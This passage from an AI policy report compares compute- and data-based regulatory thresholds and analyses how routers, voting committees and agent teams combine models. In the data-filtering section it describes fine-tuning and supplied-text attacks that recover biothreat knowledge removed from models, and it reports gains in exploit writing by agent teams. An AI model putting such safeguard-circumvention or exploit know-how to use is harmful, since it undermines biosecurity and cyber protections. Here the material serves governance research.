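A fixed threshold also covers more and more models as chips get cheaper and companies spend more. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26. CSIS counted about eighteen models above 10^25 FLOP as of May 2026, so even the low end of the forecast would be nearly six times as many in under three years. If McCandlish is right that outsiders overestimate compute, forecasts that start from outside estimates may be too high. Still, a regulator that expected to examine a handful of models could end up with hundreds, most of them well behind the frontier.

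The alternative is a relative threshold, which covers every model within some factor of the largest run so far. Kumar and Manning find that a threshold at one tenth of the largest run would capture 14 to 16 new models each year through 2028. In *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), the Center for Data Innovation likewise argues that the legal definition of a frontier model should change with the technology, so that it doesn't burden relatively benign models.

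A relative line keeps the regulator's workload stable, but it moves in the opposite direction from the compute that a given dangerous ability requires. Suppose the largest run grows 4.3-fold a year, the average rate that Our World in Data gives for notable models since 2010, and algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability threefold a year:

| | Fixed line | One tenth of the largest run | Compute for an ability that took 10^26 in 2026 |
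|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 10^26 | 9.4 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
| December 2027 | 10^26 | 4.0 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| December 2028 | 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| December 2029 | 10^26 | 7.5 × 10^27 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

In December 2026 all three figures are nearly the same. Three years later the relative threshold is about 2,000 times as high as the compute needed for the ability in the last column. If that ability is, say, competent help with a biological weapon, the relative threshold has become useless for catching models that have it, and the fixed threshold isn't much better. A legislature worried about a specific ability should lower its threshold every year.

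A relative threshold makes more sense if the worry is about surprises. Nobody knows what the model from the largest training run will be able to do, whereas by 2029 people will have had three years to study 2026's models and prepare for them. Heim and Koessler treat algorithmic progress as a reason to lower the threshold, and evidence that models of a certain size are safe, or a growing burden on small developers, as a reason to raise it. They also mention how well society can defend itself, which could justify different decisions for different abilities. Companies can patch software within weeks of learning about a flaw, but defences against a new pathogen take much longer.

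A relative line would also be hard for developers to apply, because whether it covers a model depends on the size of someone else's training run, which is usually a trade secret. A developer would have to rely on a regulator's announcement or on outside estimates, and a rival's larger run could end the developer's duties even if its own model hadn't changed. California's Department of Technology must consider whether developers can tell before training that SB 53 will apply to them. It would therefore have some trouble recommending a relative line unless the state first required the largest developers to disclose how much compute they use for training.

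## Thresholds based on training data

A rule about training data can limit how much data a developer uses, usually counted in tokens, or it can depend on what the data contain, such as virus genomes or working exploits. The amount of data adds little to what a compute threshold already measures, but the content can matter a lot, and a compute threshold does not measure it.

### Counting tokens

Since C ≈ 6ND, a compute threshold T already limits model size and data together. A model reaches the threshold when

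N × D = T / 6

For T = 10^26, a developer could train 70 billion parameters on up to 238 trillion tokens, or 2 trillion active parameters on up to 8.3 trillion. A token threshold drops N from the rule, so it treats models of very different size alike:

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Training compute by 6ND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 |
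| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |

The technical report *Kimi K2* gives the figures for Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A threshold of 14 trillion tokens would cover all four models and one of 16 trillion would cover none, although the largest took about 53 times as much compute to train as the smallest. DeepMind's scaling formula predicts a loss of 1.95 for the smallest and 1.82 for the largest, a wider gap than it predicts for a tenfold increase in compute from the 70-billion-parameter model.

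None of the laws in force relies on a token count alone. The EU's AI Act comes closest in Recital 98, an explanatory passage that helps interpret the law. The recital, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, treats a model as significantly general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on "a large amount of data", but it doesn't specify how many tokens that is.

### Kinds of data in the law

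Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from its scientific panel. It must consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII, which include the quality or size of the data set, "for example measured through tokens", and the type of inputs and outputs, such as biological sequences. Recital 111 calls for an overall assessment, so neither of these criteria has a cut-off or a fixed weight.

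This lets the Commission designate a modest model trained on unusually good data about a dangerous subject, but the developer can't work out beforehand whether its model will be designated. The power also covers only general-purpose models, and a model that handles only DNA might not be one.

In the United States, Executive Order 14110 instead set a numerical threshold for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data", meaning the strings of letters that represent DNA, RNA and proteins. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* explains that the order's interim definition put this threshold at 10^23 operations, compared with 10^26 for models in general. A lower threshold makes sense for specialised models that can be dangerous without being large. It lapsed with the order, and the three state laws that kept the 10^26 figure did not include it.

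The Arc Institute, an American research organisation, released the DNA model Evo 2 in 2025. It has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, which comes to about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, 22 times the biological threshold but well under the general one. However, its developers had left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, because of the risk of misuse. The order's wording did not distinguish those genomes from others, such as that of wheat.

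The word "primarily" also excluded some models trained on large amounts of biological data. If a company trained a general model with 5 × 10^25 operations and a tenth of the tokens were biological sequences, those sequences would account for 5 × 10^24 operations, fifty times the lower threshold. But neither threshold would cover the model, because it would not be trained primarily on biology and its total would be below the general threshold.

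### Grading biological data by hazard

*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, February 2026) and *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, February 2026) propose sorting the data more finely, into five Biosecurity Data Levels from BDL-0 to BDL-4. A data set's level depends on how much it would help a model acquire certain dangerous abilities, such as predicting or designing more transmissible variants of a pandemic pathogen. The name alludes to laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales are otherwise unrelated.

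The proposal would keep most biological data open and protect only a narrow band, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). Axios reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed the proposal. The abstract of the *Science* article describes what they endorsed more loosely, as a plea about the use of such AI systems.

Controls of this kind apply to whoever holds the data, before anyone trains a model, regardless of how little compute training would take. A legislature could also use the levels as a threshold, for example by attaching duties to any model trained on data at BDL-3 or above. This would be a better test than "primarily biological sequence data" because it would cover models trained on even a small amount of hazardous data, without covering those trained only on harmless data such as wheat sequences.

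The most hazardous data may also be the most useful in an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), an essay by a University of Virginia researcher who favors the proposal, suggests that the controls might have restricted much of the early research on the virus. Laboratories were measuring how mutations in the spike protein affected the virus's ability to bind to human cells and evade antibodies. Vaccine designers need those measurements, as would anyone trying to design a more dangerous virus. An emergency procedure for releasing restricted data would help, but it would have to work in the first weeks of an outbreak.

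An alternative is to control access to finished models. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, assigns risk levels to biological AI tools and recommends checking who wants to use them. This approach can account for what a tool does regardless of its training data, but it comes too late for a model whose weights are already public.

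### Same compute, different data

Holding compute fixed and changing only the data isolates the effect of content. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered text. For the others, a program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list based on 24,453 documents about subjects related to biological threats. The stricter filter removed every flagged document, which was about 8% of all documents in the main training set and 9% in a smaller set used at the end of training.

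Each model took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP to train, by the 6ND estimate. Filtering changed neither the compute nor the token count, and both were far below every legal threshold.

The researchers then tested the models on subjects such as virology and genetic engineering, chosen as a safe proxy for weapons knowledge. They had trained the unfiltered model until it got about half the questions right on the original four-option test. The filtered models did worse, and on a harder version that hid the alternative answers, they did no better than guessing. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

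The filtered models also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material, even after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 305 million tokens of biothreat-related text. Earlier safeguards, added after training, typically failed within a few hundred steps. The attack was still small, taking 17 hours on two chips and using about 1/1,800 of the original training compute. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that an attacker's main constraint may be getting good data. The documents and test questions the study used cost more than $200,000 to create.

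The models were small, and multiple-choice questions measure factual knowledge better than they measure the ability to use it. Even so, the result is a problem for any rule based only on quantities, because two models can have the same design, size, token count and training compute but differ considerably in what they know about a dangerous subject.

Moonshot AI made a similar comparison with a much larger model, and the effect was weaker. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, a mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Moonshot saw hacking ability rise steadily as it scaled up this further training. The company traced the rise to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks. AsiaOne's *Moonshot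 curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company wanted to avoid advancing the frontier of cyber capability with a model anyone can download.

Moonshot's test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that a version trained without the removals solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. The removals doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But the original K3 had solved only 33.3%, so the released model still scored about 48 percentage points higher than its predecessor, a gain about five times as large as the 9.5-point reduction from the removals.

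K3.1 Pro's gain over K3 can't be attributed to data alone, because the two models weren't trained with equal compute. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* credits "substantially larger post-training compute" for the model's general improvement. General coding practice probably taught the model most of what it needed to write exploits.

This may also be why filtering worked better for biology. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering suppresses precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not general tendencies such as toxicity, where earlier experiments had mixed results. Writing an exploit takes some specialised knowledge and a lot of ordinary programming skill, which no developer of a coding model would filter out. A simpler possible explanation is that Moonshot made its cuts in the later stages of training, so K3.1 Pro may have kept whatever K3 had learned about security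 in its main run. The published results don't distinguish between these two explanations.

The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) reported results from new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. On three of them, K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5, which had been at the closed-weight frontier in June. K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach that level, though neither model completed the institute's hardest range. A rule that applied only to models trained on cyberattack material might well have exempted K3.1 Pro.

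### Counting and inspecting the data

Even a simple token count depends on whether repeated text is counted each time. The D in 6ND includes repeats, but a legislator interested in how much a model could have learned might prefer to count each text once. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, the fine-tuning attack made two passes through its documents, so its 305 million tokens included only about 152 million unique ones. The filtered models were also trained on a little of their text more than once to reach 550 billion tokens, so their unique token count would be lower than the unfiltered model's.

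Tokens are also not a standard unit. Developers split text in different ways, so the same book can contain more tokens for one model than for another. For Evo 2, each letter of DNA is a token, so a regulator would learn very little by comparing its 9.3 trillion training tokens with the 15 trillion word fragments used to train Llama 3.

Synthetic data make it harder to establish how much data a model was trained on and what kind. The *Kimi K2* report describes a large-scale pipeline for generating examples of agents at work, followed by reinforcement learning in real and synthetic environments. A token count could include the model's own attempts at tasks, but an inspector concerned about hacking would learn more from the tasks the developer set. This was true of K3.1 Pro, where some of the relevant material was security exercises.

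Secrecy is another problem. Outsiders can estimate compute from the hardware, but they can't judge the content of a data set without access to it or a reliable description. O'Brien and colleagues note that several leading developers have mentioned filtering their training data, but none has given precise details of what it removed or how it checked the result. Even an open-weight release can leave the training data and development history opaque, as Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* points out.

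A regulator with access to the training data could search it with a practical amount of computing. The filtering run in *Deep Ignorance* took about a day and a half on 80 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At the same rate, filtering 15 trillion tokens would take around six weeks, and a large developer could use more chips to finish much sooner. Deciding what counts as hazardous is harder. When the researchers had a trained classifier review the documents flagged by keywords in the smaller data set, it cleared almost half of them, so a rule based on keywords alone would have excluded a lot of ordinary biology. A developer also can't simply publish what it removed to prove that it did the filtering. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents they filtered out as a precaution.

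Finally, a model can obtain knowledge after training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking, another safeguard, trains a model so that harmful material disrupts its internal processing. It made it harder for models to use the supplied text. No combination of safeguards tested withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

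This can be useful to a company that keeps its model on its own servers, since it could train on filtered data and give only trusted users access to a database of the missing material. For open models, O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can search for a dangerous passage may gain little from having a model read it. That seems right for a single fact that is easy to find, but it is less reassuring when an agent searches hundreds of papers and combines what it finds. Inspecting the model's training data would not reveal which papers the agent used.

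## How composed systems work and what composition adds

An agent that combines findings from hundreds of papers gets part of its ability from its scaffold. Stephen Fowler's 2023 post *Scaffolded LLMs: Less Obvious Concerns* (linked in Raemon's Alignment Forum wiki entry, *AI "Agent" Scaffolds*) extended the term to systems with several different models. Earlier writers had used it for software that calls one language model repeatedly.

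Fowler's examples varied widely in size. One scaffold only added "Let's think step by step" to each question. SwiftSage gave simple decisions to a small, cheap model and hard ones to a large, expensive model. The biggest example was a simulated town in which a separate copy of GPT-3.5 controlled each resident. Fowler counted the whole town as one system and speculated that people might soon give such a community a task and let it divide the labour itself.

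Fowler was unsure whether a large system could correct the errors of its parts. In theory, quantum engineers can build a reliable circuit from unreliable components if each component's error rate is low enough. But that theory usually assumes that errors are random, and Fowler expected different language models to make many of the same mistakes. Most later research on what composition adds relates to this doubt.

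### One task in five designs

Suppose a company asks whether it can cancel a supply contract in March without paying a penalty. The contract is 200 pages long and has six amendments. The last one lengthened the notice period, so the correct answer is no.

The simplest design is one model in a scaffold. The model searches the contract for "termination", reads the clause and decides whether to search further or answer. Everything it has read stays in one running text, so each step can draw on all the earlier ones. If it stops before reading the sixth amendment, it will answer yes, and nothing in the system will correct it.

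A router chooses a model for each request. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes Fugu, a router the Japanese company sells. Fugu is a language model, but it doesn't write anything. As it processes a request, a small added layer converts its internal numbers into a score for each available model, and the software calls the model with the highest score. To train Fugu, Sakana AI ran every available model several times on questions with known answers and taught Fugu to predict which would do best. It then refined Fugu's choices on complete tasks such as coding jobs. The contract question would go to whichever model Fugu rated highest for legal documents. On longer jobs, Fugu can choose again at every turn.

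In a third design, a lead model delegates to workers. Sakana AI's larger product, Fugu-Ultra, writes a plan of up to five steps. For each step, it chooses a worker model, writes an instruction, and lists which earlier results the worker may see. For the contract, one worker might read the main text, another the amendments and a third the relevant law, and a fourth would write the answer from their three reports. The worker reading the amendments wouldn't see the first worker's conclusions. Sakana AI separates the workers because otherwise the first one to act tends to set the direction for the rest.

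A committee that votes is simpler. The software sends the whole question to, say, five models, counts the answers and returns the most common one. The members can also be five copies of one model, whose answers will differ because the software normally picks each token partly at random. No member receives another's answer. The software has to recognise when two answers agree, which is easy for yes-or-no answers and hard for ten-page memos.

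Components can also criticise or merge each other's answers. In a debate, each model reads the others' answers and revises its own, usually over several rounds. If one model has found the sixth amendment, the others can then add it to their answers, which can't happen in a vote, but that model may also abandon the right answer after reading theirs. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) arranges models in layers and gives each model all the answers from the previous layer as extra input. In the smallest version, several models called proposers each write an answer, and another model, the aggregator, combines them into one.

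Real products mix these designs, and the user may not notice. Both versions of Fugu look like a single model from the outside, since they take a question and return one answer.

### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose three members each answer a yes-or-no question correctly with probability p, independently of one another. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which has probability

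p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If each member of a committee is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three is right 89.6% of the time. All three are right 51.2% of the time, and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time. A majority of five is right 94.2% of the time, and a majority of fifteen 99.6%. But majority voting lowers accuracy when each member is right less than half the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of five 32%.

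Voting helps most in long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). If three copies vote at every step, the chance of an error at each step falls from 1% to about 0.03%, and the whole task succeeds about 97% of the time, for three times the computation. This works only if the copies vote at every step. If each copy does all 100 steps alone and they vote only on the final result, the chance that at least two finish without an error is about 30%, lower than the 37% for a single copy.

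*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) took this idea to an extreme with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, which takes at most 63 moves, and failed almost completely with more.

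Each call to the model, a small one called gpt-4.1-mini, dealt with a single move. The model received the strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new positions. The software kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If there is only one competing wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If the model makes an error on one step in a thousand, about the rate the researchers saw when its responses were short, a lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of completing all the moves correctly. A lead of three gives 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues required three, and the system completed the puzzle without a mistake. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task would need only slightly more votes per step.

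The experiment shows that a system can reliably finish a task that none of its components could finish alone. But the prompt contained the strategy, so the models only had to carry it out. The task also split into tiny steps, and the software could immediately check whether two answers matched, which is true of few valuable tasks.

The errors also had to be close to independent. In two trial runs over the same 10,000 sampled positions, no position produced an error both times. To keep errors independent, the software discarded any response that was too long or badly formatted, because such responses suggested that the model's reasoning had gone wrong and tended to fail at the same steps. Even so, one step took 18 rounds of voting.

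### Shared mistakes

A simple way to model shared mistakes is to assume that some questions defeat every member at once. Suppose each member is still right 80% of the time, but on 10% of questions all of them are wrong together, and on the other 90% their errors are independent. (Each must then be right on eight ninths of those.) The percentage of correct majority answers is:

| Members | Independent errors | All wrong together on 10% of questions | Identical errors |
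|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% | 80.0% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% | 80.0% |
| 15 | 99.6% | 90.0% | 80.0% |

In the middle column, no committee can do better than 90%, however many members it has.

Real models share a lot of mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second collection of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

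Some of this agreement probably comes from errors in the test. Researchers have had to correct the answer key of the test that the 71 models took, and where a key is wrong, good models will agree on a right answer that is marked wrong. Such errors can hardly account for all of the agreement. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even higher rate of agreement, 87%, among models that got the same legal question wrong, often because one wrong option looked attractive. A majority vote of the 15 models tested was right 84.3% of the time, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

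Shared mistakes also come in degrees, because a question can be somewhat harder for every model without defeating them all. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) represents this with a hidden difficulty that affects all members, and derives the error rate that remains as the committee grows without limit:

E = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − p) / √ρ)

Here p is each member's accuracy, ρ is the correlation between members (0 for none, 1 for identical), and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each member is right 80% of the time and the correlation is 0.5, an infinitely large committee is still wrong on 11.7% of questions. At a correlation of 0.78, it is wrong on 17%, only slightly better than a single member's 20%.

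Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, estimated the figure of 0.78 for 67 models from 21 providers on competition mathematics. Chen argues that even a good estimate of the correlation between pairs of models isn't enough to determine how well a system can do, because the limit depends on how often all its members fail at once. For example, three models can each be wrong half the time, with the errors of any two uncorrelated, and still fail together at different rates. If either exactly one or all three are wrong on every question, with the four possible cases equally likely, all three fail together on a quarter of questions. If instead either none or exactly two are wrong on every question, again with the four cases equally likely, all three never fail together.

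A router or vote has to return some member's answer, so if every member is wrong on a share β of the questions, it can be right on at most 1 − β of them. All 67 models failed on 17 of the 330 mathematics problems, so β was 5.2% and the ceiling 94.8%. The best single model scored 83.6%, which seems to leave plenty of room for improvement, but it is hard to tell which model is right on which question. Chen tried four routers on a smaller pool of 15 models and an easier mix of questions, and none was clearly better than always using the best model. One router used GPT-5-mini to choose a model based on descriptions of each one's strengths, and it sent every question to the strongest model.

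Multiple-choice tests can make this ceiling look higher than it is, because with enough models, at least one will usually guess right. Chen gave models the same 79 graduate-level science questions with and without the answer options. There were ten questions that every model got wrong without the options, and none with them. People rarely give an AI system a list of possible answers, so the result without options is closer to ordinary use.

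### Mixing strong and weak models

Committees often do worse than their best member even when the errors are independent. Suppose one member is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%. The majority is right 79.2% of the time, because the two weaker members sometimes outvote the strong one. Chen found that, across all 455 possible committees of three from the pool of 15, a vote scored on average 10 percentage points below the committee's best member on hard questions and 2 points below on easier ones.

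Related models make this worse because they tend to give the same answers. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models that answer questions about images. Five came from one family, and their shared errors helped outvote the best model on questions it had answered correctly. A vote weighted by the models' reliability scored 86.70%, against 86.29% for the best model alone.

Combining different models helps when they are about equally good. Chen compared three different models of similar accuracy with three samples from the single best model, and the mixed group scored 2.7 points higher on average. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared committees chosen for their diversity with others of the same overall ability. The diverse committees gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, but the largest reduction was 4.3 per 100 questions.

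An earlier dispute about merging answers concerned the same point. Wang, Wang and colleagues reported in 2024 that a Mixture-of-Agents built only from open models scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 57.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni, then a leading model. The score is the percentage of instructions on which a language-model judge prefers the system's response to a reference response. Weaker models seemed able to beat a stronger one by pooling their different abilities.

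*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the gain from merging answers depends on using different models. The study used six open models with individual scores from 25.4% to 53.1%. Merging one answer from each, in a two-layer version of the original design, scored 59.1%. Merging six answers from the best model scored 65.7%. Merging helped in both cases, but including answers from the weaker models lowered the score.

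A further experiment used three small models that specialised in general knowledge, mathematics and code. The relevant specialist alone beat an even mixture of all three, by 49.5% to 42.9% on a test of reasoning about code and by 69.6% to 64.4% on mathematics, although different specialities ought to favour a mixture. When six answers from the mathematics specialist were merged into one, the result scored 68.4% with the general model merging and 69.8% with the specialist merging, so composition added almost nothing there. The choice of merging model also matters, since a weak one can turn good answers into a worse one.

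### Dividing the work

In voting and merging, every member gets the same question. When a lead model divides a task, the workers do different parts of it and can together produce something no member would have produced alone. Chen's ceiling doesn't apply to such a system, but its members have to communicate, which has drawbacks.

The largest controlled comparison is Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, in five designs: a single agent, workers who never communicate, workers under a lead agent, equals who debate, and a combination of the last two. Every design had the same tools, instructions and total number of steps, so members of a team had fewer steps each. The table gives the change in average score relative to the single agent for five of the six sets:

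| Tasks | Best team design | Worst team design |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | +6% | −11% |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

On financial analysis, the success rate rose from 34.9% for one agent to 63.1% for a team with a lead. One agent had to search news reports and company filings one after another, while several workers could search them at once. The planning tasks could not be usefully divided. In one example, a single agent made a wall from six blocks in three turns: it looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and crafted the wall. The team gave the recipe to one worker, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Only the third worker's job was necessary, and the others used up steps and messages.

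Kim, Gu and colleagues also estimate that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of the tasks, because there is less left to gain while the overhead of coordination stays the same. This figure is a rough guide at best, because the statistical model behind it explains only about 37% of the variation in results, and two of the six sets had only 20 tasks for each configuration. In the team of workers that never communicated, software joined the answers together without a vote, so the team's poor results aren't evidence against committees that vote.

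*TeamBench* (2026) found a similar pattern with 13 models and fixed roles. Models that did badly alone often improved a lot in a team, by up to 20 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The strongest, Claude Opus 4.7, improved only from 35.6% to 37.8%, and two others that did relatively well alone did worse in a team.

Working well with teammates is also a different ability from doing a task well. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), all 19 models passed most of the basic tasks, but their scores fell by 20 to 47 points when a teammate created a problem. Test scores for the separate components are therefore not enough to predict how the system will perform.

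### Can weaker models match a stronger one?

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) tested this directly. The study used Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, on twelve tasks, including speeding up code for graphics chips, writing a mathematical proof in a form a computer can check, and building an exploit for a web browser. Each agent worked for 12 hours and could submit solutions to a program that scored them.

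The agents worked in teams of ten with no leader or assigned roles, and shared results on a common forum. The researchers ran ten such teams separately and kept the best solution. On ten of the twelve tasks, this solution beat the best one from 100 agents working alone. The researchers also tried a single team of 100 on four of the tasks, and the ten small teams did better on all four.

Their explanation uses the standard formula for the best of several random draws. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of N attempts is on average

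μ + σ × a(N)

where a(N) is about 1.54 for ten attempts and 2.51 for a hundred. On one machine-learning task, lone agents averaged 52.1 points with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score about 82. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should score about 92. Working together raises the average, and having several separate teams still leaves some luck to exploit. A single team of 100 gets only one draw, and its members copy each other's solutions until they are all trying the same thing.

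To compare teams of the small model with a stronger model, the researchers ran GPT-5.6-sol, a frontier model from OpenAI though no longer its best, five times on each of eight tasks and spent the same amount of money on the teams. The teams won on four of the eight tasks. On the proof, one GPT-5.6-sol agent beat one team, but eight teams together scored 52.0 points out of 100, against 47.9 for the best of the five GPT-5.6-sol runs. A single agent using the small model averaged 3.5 on that task, and the best of 100 such agents scored 19.0.

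A team of models can do far better than its members do alone, at least when a program can score every attempt. Wang, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that without such a program, choosing the best team would be a separate problem. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), which they cite, found that teams left to discuss a problem settle on a compromise worse than their best member's answer.

Teams with a lead agent did worse in these experiments. On one task, the best of ten teams with a lead scored 68.4, while teams without one averaged 76.5, because workers had to wait for the lead and could learn of each other's discoveries only through it. This doesn't really contradict the result for financial analysis, where the work divides into parts that can be planned in advance. In a 12-hour search for a faster program, nobody knows beforehand which discovery will matter.

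Sakana AI's results show that a system with a trained lead can outscore components that are already strong. Fugu-Ultra drew on a pool that included Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It scored 73.7% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, against 69.2% for the best of those three, and 82.1% against 78.2% on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many academic subjects, the scores were almost level, at 50.0% against 49.8%. Sakana AI's *Announcing Fugu-Ultra v1.1 and Claude Code interface for Fugu* reports that the next version beat Fable 5, a stronger model outside its pool, on complex coding and reasoning tasks. Sakana AI's *Introducing Fugu Max and Fugu Ultra v2* (2026) announced a cheaper system that draws on the company's largest pool of open and specialised models so far.

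The router's results were more uneven. It scored 80.2% on Terminal-Bench, beating all three models. On that benchmark it switched between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 during a task and used Opus at critical points in debugging. On SWE-Bench Pro it scored 59.0%, ten points below what it would have scored by always choosing Opus. Chen's routers picked a model once, from the text of the question. A router that chooses again after every step can also take into account which approaches have failed, which probably explains some of the difference in results.

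Composition adds most when the components can already do each part of a task some of the time and something in the system can identify which attempts succeeded. Otherwise the system usually does no better than its strongest component, and a poorly designed one can do much worse. The contract question has no scoring program. If all five members of a committee overlook the sixth amendment, they will vote for the wrong answer, and adding ten more members who read contracts the same way won't help. The company would need a better model, or a scaffold that makes some model read every amendment.

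Exploit writing is at the other end, because a program can test whether an exploit works. On the browser task, where progress is scored from 0 to 16, single agents averaged 3.75 and teams of ten averaged 5.40. The teams' average is still far from a complete exploit, but Wang, Chen and colleagues warn that evaluations of single agents may understate what parallel teams can do.

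## Which number applies to a composed system?

Suppose an integrator, a company that assembles systems from models, builds a committee from three language models that other developers trained. Each model took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and the law imposes duties above 10^25 FLOP. The integrator did no training, so the committee has no training total of its own.

### Five ways to count

The simplest method is to use the figure for the largest component, here 4 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. The figure would stay the same even if the integrator added a hundred more models of that size. A law that counted this way would never cover a system built only from models below the threshold, however capable the system became.

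Adding up the training compute of all the components gives 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold. But three separate training runs are not equivalent to one run three times as large. Models trained on much the same web text learn mostly the same things, and a single run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would probably produce a better model than any of the three. The sum also doesn't reflect what the components do. A telephone agent might consist of a model that transcribes speech, a language model that writes a reply and a model that reads it aloud. If each took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the agent's total would exceed the threshold, although the agent could do little that the language model couldn't do in writing.

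The sum would also cross the threshold if the integrator ran just one of the models three times and took a vote. Any popular AI service runs many copies of its model at once, so a rule that counted every copy would give a busier service a higher figure.

Counting each distinct model only once avoids this, since three copies then come to 4 × 10^24. However, copies can achieve more together than one does alone. The parallel teams in the previous section consisted entirely of copies of one small model, and this method would give a team of a hundred the same figure as a single agent. It is also unclear when two models are distinct. Suppose the integrator fine-tunes three versions of one model, for law, medicine and code, using 1% of the original compute each time. It now has three different models of 4.04 × 10^24 each, which add up to 1.21 × 10^25. About two thirds of that total comes from counting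 the original run a second and third time.

Another option is to count each training run once, even if several models descend from it. The three fine-tuned versions then total 4.12 × 10^24 operations. This is the most defensible of the sums because it includes every operation actually performed and counts none twice. It also gives a higher figure to a committee of unrelated models than to one of related models, and unrelated models tend to share fewer mistakes. But in the studies described earlier, mixing different models improved results by only a few percentage points, which hardly justifies a figure three times as high.

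Someone would also have to decide whether a teacher model counts as an ancestor. If it does, a large teacher could by itself put a small model over the threshold, as with the distilled model discussed earlier.

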